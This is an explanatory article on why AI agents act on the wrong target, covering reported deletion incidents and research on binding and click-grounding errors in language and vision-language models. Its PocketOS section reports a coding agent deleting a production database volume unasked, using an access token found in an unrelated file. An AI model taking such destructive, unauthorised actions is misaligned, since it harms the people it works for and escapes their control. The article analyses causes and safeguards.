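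A binding failure is also possible. If some folders were real copies and others were junctions, the agent might have read a listing that distinguished them and later mixed them up. This explanation requires such a listing in the prompt, and the full log would show whether there was one. Even with a listing, the agent could have written the same script because it mixed up the folders, because it paired each folder with the right type but the pairing did not influence the code, or because it did not know how the delete command treats junctions.

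A target can also change after the model has written it. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developer's hard drive* (February 2026) reported that a user asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to remove Python cache folders, and that the script emptied an entire drive. The reported cause was a backslash before a quotation mark, which the Windows command line did not interpret as intended. The model could have identified the right folder and still produced a command that deleted everything else.

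By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. It looks more like the agent confused two directories, though the description also fits a false belief about where the backup was.

### PocketOS's production database

The other deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing what Crane calls a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes before they reach customers.

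The agent found a mismatch in login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a delete command. The command identified the volume by an ID beginning with "3d2c42fb" and did not specify an environment. The volume held the production database, which customers were using. Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup, but Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

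When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID. By this account, the agent thought the ID referred to test storage, and its error was a false belief about what the command would affect.

Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* makes this plausible. The code in the article looks up a stored volume by a volume ID and an environment ID, so one volume ID could refer to separate data in staging and in production. If PocketOS's volume was set up this way, the agent may have had the correct ID for the staging volume and been wrong only about how much it covered. This is an inference, because the article does not discuss PocketOS.

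Alternatively, staging may have had its own ID, and the agent may have sent the production ID by mistake. That could be a binding failure, like deleting file B after being told to delete the draft. Railway's records should show whether the two environments shared an ID, but neither Crane nor Railway has reported whether they did.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence for choosing between these accounts. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution for this reason. A model asked why it deleted a database writes an explanation that fits the visible log, and it could have written much the same one after copying the wrong ID. On the available evidence, a false belief fits best because it accounts for both the missing environment in the command and the design of Railway's system. It does not explain why the agent deleted anything without permission,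 which was a separate error and would have been wrong even if only test data had disappeared.

#### Which checks could have helped

The gate that requests clarification when two candidates are nearly tied might not have triggered in either case. If PocketOS had only one volume ID, there was no second candidate, and the path to a junction is also unambiguous. The agent needed to check what the volume ID or path led to. For the files, a script could have resolved every path to its real location and stopped if that location was outside the test environment. For the database, Railway could have displayed the environment and the services using the volume before accepting the command.

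Limits on access would have prevented the deletion whatever its cause. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and did not know that it could delete volumes. In Railway's response to the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account, although narrower tokens were available. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

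#### Why a log is not enough

A complete log could rule out some explanations of the PocketOS deletion. If the agent had received only one volume ID, for example, it could not have swapped two. But if the log contained both IDs with the correct labels, and the agent sent the production one, the log would not show which of several errors produced the command. The model could have paired the IDs with the wrong labels, retrieved the wrong ID, or represented the right ID and written the other. It could also have correctly identified the ID as production's but predicted that the command would affect only staging.

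To distinguish them, a researcher would need the model's internal vectors at the point where it began to write the ID. Anthropic could rerun the saved text through Opus 4.6 and look for the pairing in those vectors, but Crane and Railway don't have access to the vectors. They could replay the text with the two labels swapped and see whether the agent sends the other ID. If it did, that would show that the agent can follow the labels in this setting, but not what caused the original error.

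## Confusing objects in images and controls on screens

Many agents operate software the way a person does, by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent may see the draft and the final contract as two rows in a window, each with its own "Delete" button. It has to work out from the picture which button belongs to which file.

Vision-language models read images together with text. *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) describes their most common design, which has three parts. A vision encoder turns small patches of the image into vectors, a projector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them along with the text. The phrase "red square" puts the colour next to the shape, but a square in an image may cover several patches, whose vectors mix its colour,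 outline and position. The model has to group each object's patches, keep them separate from those of other objects, and match them to the words in the question.

### Search, counting and description

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on tasks from research on human vision. In the search task, the models had to detect whether a target was present among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, every model was always right. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially with more. The number of objects alone therefore can't explain the errors. A model can find the circle by colour alone, but it must combine colour and shape to identify the L. People make similar mistakes,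 called illusory conjunctions, when they cannot attend to each object in turn.

In the counting task, accuracy was high for up to five objects and dropped sharply at six or more. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all objects looked the same. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects with shared features. But identical objects have no differing features to exchange, so the task mainly tests whether a model can keep similar objects apart, which is Jackendoff's problem of two.

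The description task comes closer to testing for swaps. Its images contained 8 to 15 objects, and Campbell and colleagues counted the "feature triplets" in each. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because a model that mixes up their features could report a yellow X. Models made more errors when describing images with more triplets. But the score counted every difference from the true description, so it included omissions as well as swaps.

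GPT-4V listed the features of several pairs of objects more accurately when each pair had its own image (100%) than when all the pairs were in one image (85%). An agent might likewise make fewer errors if it cropped a screenshot to one row at a time.

These four models have since been superseded, but shared features still cause errors in some newer open models. In *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the one object missing from a caption. In four models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy was 22 to 43 percentage points lower when the objects shared colours and shapes. Simple scenes are much easier. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Qwen3-VL-8B identified the correct object out of three every time in artificial images and 88% of the time in composite photographs.

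Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. They then trained one version of the model to answer search questions directly, and another to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape first. Both were nearly perfect when the image contained one target. With more targets, only the version that wrote down the objects remained accurate, although extra targets should make the search easier.

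Haputhanthri and colleagues found a similar difference in counting. After training on images with at most ten objects, the direct version scored 0% on larger counts. This is weaker evidence about binding, since a model that had only learned never to answer above ten would also score 0%. They conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but they trained the models separately for each task, so it is unclear how far the benefit extends.

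### Places as tags

In text, models tag names and attributes with binding IDs. For images, Assouel and colleagues found "position IDs", which represent an object's place independently of its colour and shape. When a model receives a picture of a red square and a blue circle with the words "This is an image with a red square and a", some attention heads first retrieve the red square's position ID. Others select the ID of the object still to be described, and a third group uses that ID to retrieve "blue" and "circle" from the image.

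Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, an earlier version of the same paper, tested this by exchanging the IDs of two objects in Qwen2-VL-7B. Each image contained four objects, and the model had to name the colour of a given shape. They used Feng and Steinhardt's arithmetic, but applied it to the keys at the objects' patches. Exchanging the IDs in layers 21 to 28 made the model name the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases. The later version extended the work to seven models and to realistic images of two coloured animals. In those images, editing the IDs redirected the answer more than 79% of the time for each of the three groups of heads in every model. These results are for the edit strength and number of heads that worked best, so they are somewhat optimistic.

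In the Qwen models, the IDs mostly encoded an object's place relative to the other objects, not its place in the image. A button could therefore get a different ID when something appears beside it, even if the button has not moved.

Saravanan and colleagues looked for tags that connect image patches with words. Their images showed, for example, a green sphere and a red cube, and the text stated which item the "green object" and the "red object" contained. They then asked LLaVA-OneVision-7B what the sphere contained. Swapping the tags at the two objects' patches reduced its accuracy from 100% to 0% for one object and 5% for the other. Swapping the tags at the two items had nearly the same effect, and swapping both pairs restored the original answers. As the researchers had predicted, swapping the tags at the colour words changed nothing, because the object and its item still had matching tags.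 Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also report, based on interventions, that vision-language models attach spatial IDs to the vectors of words.

#### Where the places come from

*The Dual Mechanisms* traces most of the information about position to the vision encoder, which spreads it over the background as well as the objects. In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping the whole vertical strips that contained a left and a right square reliably changed the answer, but swapping only the squares' own patches did not. This seems to conflict with Assouel and colleagues' finding that editing an object's own patches is enough. But they edited keys and named the object by its shape, while *The Dual Mechanisms* replaced whole vectors and asked about the object to the left or right of another.

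The same study strengthened the place information in every image patch without telling the model where the objects were. On photographs, this corrected 40% of the wrong answers from Gemma-3-4B and 54% of those from Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with 10% and 13% when it used random directions instead. Weak place information was therefore probably one cause of the errors.

Assouel and colleagues tried to repair errors on images whose objects share features. They replaced the output of the heads that select an ID with those heads' average output for the same place in images whose objects have distinct features.

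| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features after repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% |

They take the improvement as evidence that faulty position IDs cause binding errors. But the repair gave the model the correct object's position, so it could also have helped a model that failed for another reason. Even with the repair, the models recovered only 11% to 50% of the lost accuracy. Either the repair was too weak, or many errors arise at another step, such as retrieving the colour and shape.

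### Two kinds of symbol for a control

An agent has to specify which control to click. In one method, software draws a number on every control it detects, and the model writes something like "click 7". In the other, the model writes the coordinates of a point, as in "click (412, 230)".

A button's number is an arbitrary symbol, like the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The model has to bind 7 to the "Delete" button next to the draft, and if it writes 8, the click may land at the other end of the screen. The advantage of using numbers is that the model doesn't need to give the button's coordinates, because the software already has them.

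Coordinates are not arbitrary, since a small change in the numbers moves the click only slightly. But the model must convert the chosen control's location into exact numbers. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied this step in Molmo-7B, a model trained to point at objects. In layer 19, the centre of the model's attention closely matched the coordinates it wrote. When they replaced the attention for one object with the attention for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. A click can therefore go wrong because the model attends to the wrong control, or because it attends to the right one but writes inaccurate numbers.

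Numbers on the screen may also help the model tell controls apart. In *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) found that drawing symbols or grid lines on an image helps models connect objects with their descriptions. They attribute this to internal identifiers that the marks produce in both the image and the text, but their experiments did not involve screens.

### The right plan and the wrong click

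Researchers call the step from an intended control to an action on the screen "grounding". *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) counts a failure as a grounding error only if the agent's written reasoning identifies the right target but the action misses it or fails to activate it.

The share of agent failures attributed to perception or grounding varies widely between studies. *Plover* (2026) reported 7 perception errors and 5 grounding failures in which agents selected the wrong element despite a correct intention. If both counts come from the same 26 cases, together they account for 46%. *ElderBench* (2026) examined all 63 failures of the phone agent AutoGLM on 130 tasks and attributed only two (3.2%) to errors in perception or in carrying out an action. Misunderstood requests and attempts to use unavailable functions made up 57.1%, and faulty planning or losing track of the task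 another 33.3%. *Agent S2* (2025) found that planning failures were the most common kind in its own agent, whereas earlier studies had named grounding as a main cause.

*EgoUseBench* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 90.2% of failures in its ordinary computer-use setting, but for a different measure. It counts "linking" errors, in which the agent did not match the user's description or picture to a suitable item on a website. An agent that chose the wrong item and then clicked exactly where it intended would be included. Many of these errors may be reference failures, and they do not show that the agent clicked somewhere other than where it intended.

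The categories also don't separate binding failures from poor aim. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) puts wrong coordinates and wrong controls into one category. *OSReward* (2026) is more precise, reserving "action errors" for cases where both the plan and the target element were correct. Even under this stricter definition, if an agent writes "I'll click Delete next to the draft" and clicks the button in the row below, the click counts as a grounding error whether the agent aimed too low or paired the draft with the wrong button.

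### Binding, poor aim or small targets

The published examples suggest that aim and target size matter. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes an agent that had to select only the "2" in "H2O" and often selected other characters too. The request was clear and the target was tiny, so poor aim could explain the error without a binding failure. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), an agent selected the right paragraphs in Word but repeatedly clicked buttons next to the one for line spacing. Random inaccuracy should scatter the clicks, so the repetition suggests a constant error in aim or a confusion between similar icons.

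Button size can strongly affect how often an agent misses. Suppose an agent aims at the centre of a button and its horizontal error has a standard deviation of 10 pixels. It will miss a button 60 pixels wide about 0.3% of the time, and one 20 pixels wide about 32% of the time. If the small buttons are side by side, almost all of these misses will hit an immediate neighbour. The log would then show a click on another item from the same screen, much like a swap error, although the agent had chosen the right button.

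Other wrong clicks could come from either poor aim or interference. *ScienceBoard* (2025) describes agents that opened the wrong file, often because of grounding problems, and then entered data into it. In a list of files, the row next to the target usually looks like it, so either cause could lead to the same mistake.

An experiment could separate poor aim from confusion between similar items by changing one property at a time. Enlarging the buttons, while keeping their labels and the distances between their centres the same, would mainly help an agent with poor aim. Giving the rows more distinct names and icons, without changing any sizes or positions, would mainly help an agent that confuses similar items.

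Replacing coordinates with numbered marks would be a less clear test, because the marks remove the need to aim and may also make the controls easier to tell apart. Another condition could show the numbers but still require the agent to write coordinates. If the agent did better there than without the marks, that would suggest that the marks help it identify the control. Further improvement when it can answer with a number would point to poor aim. Shuffling the numbers between trials would check that the agent reads them instead of relying on their usual order.

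With an open model, researchers could also compare where the model attended with where it clicked in the failed runs, as Haputhanthri and colleagues did for objects. If attention centred on the draft's button and the click landed just below it, that would suggest poor aim. If attention centred on the other file's button, the error arose before the model wrote any coordinates, and a binding failure would be a serious possibility.
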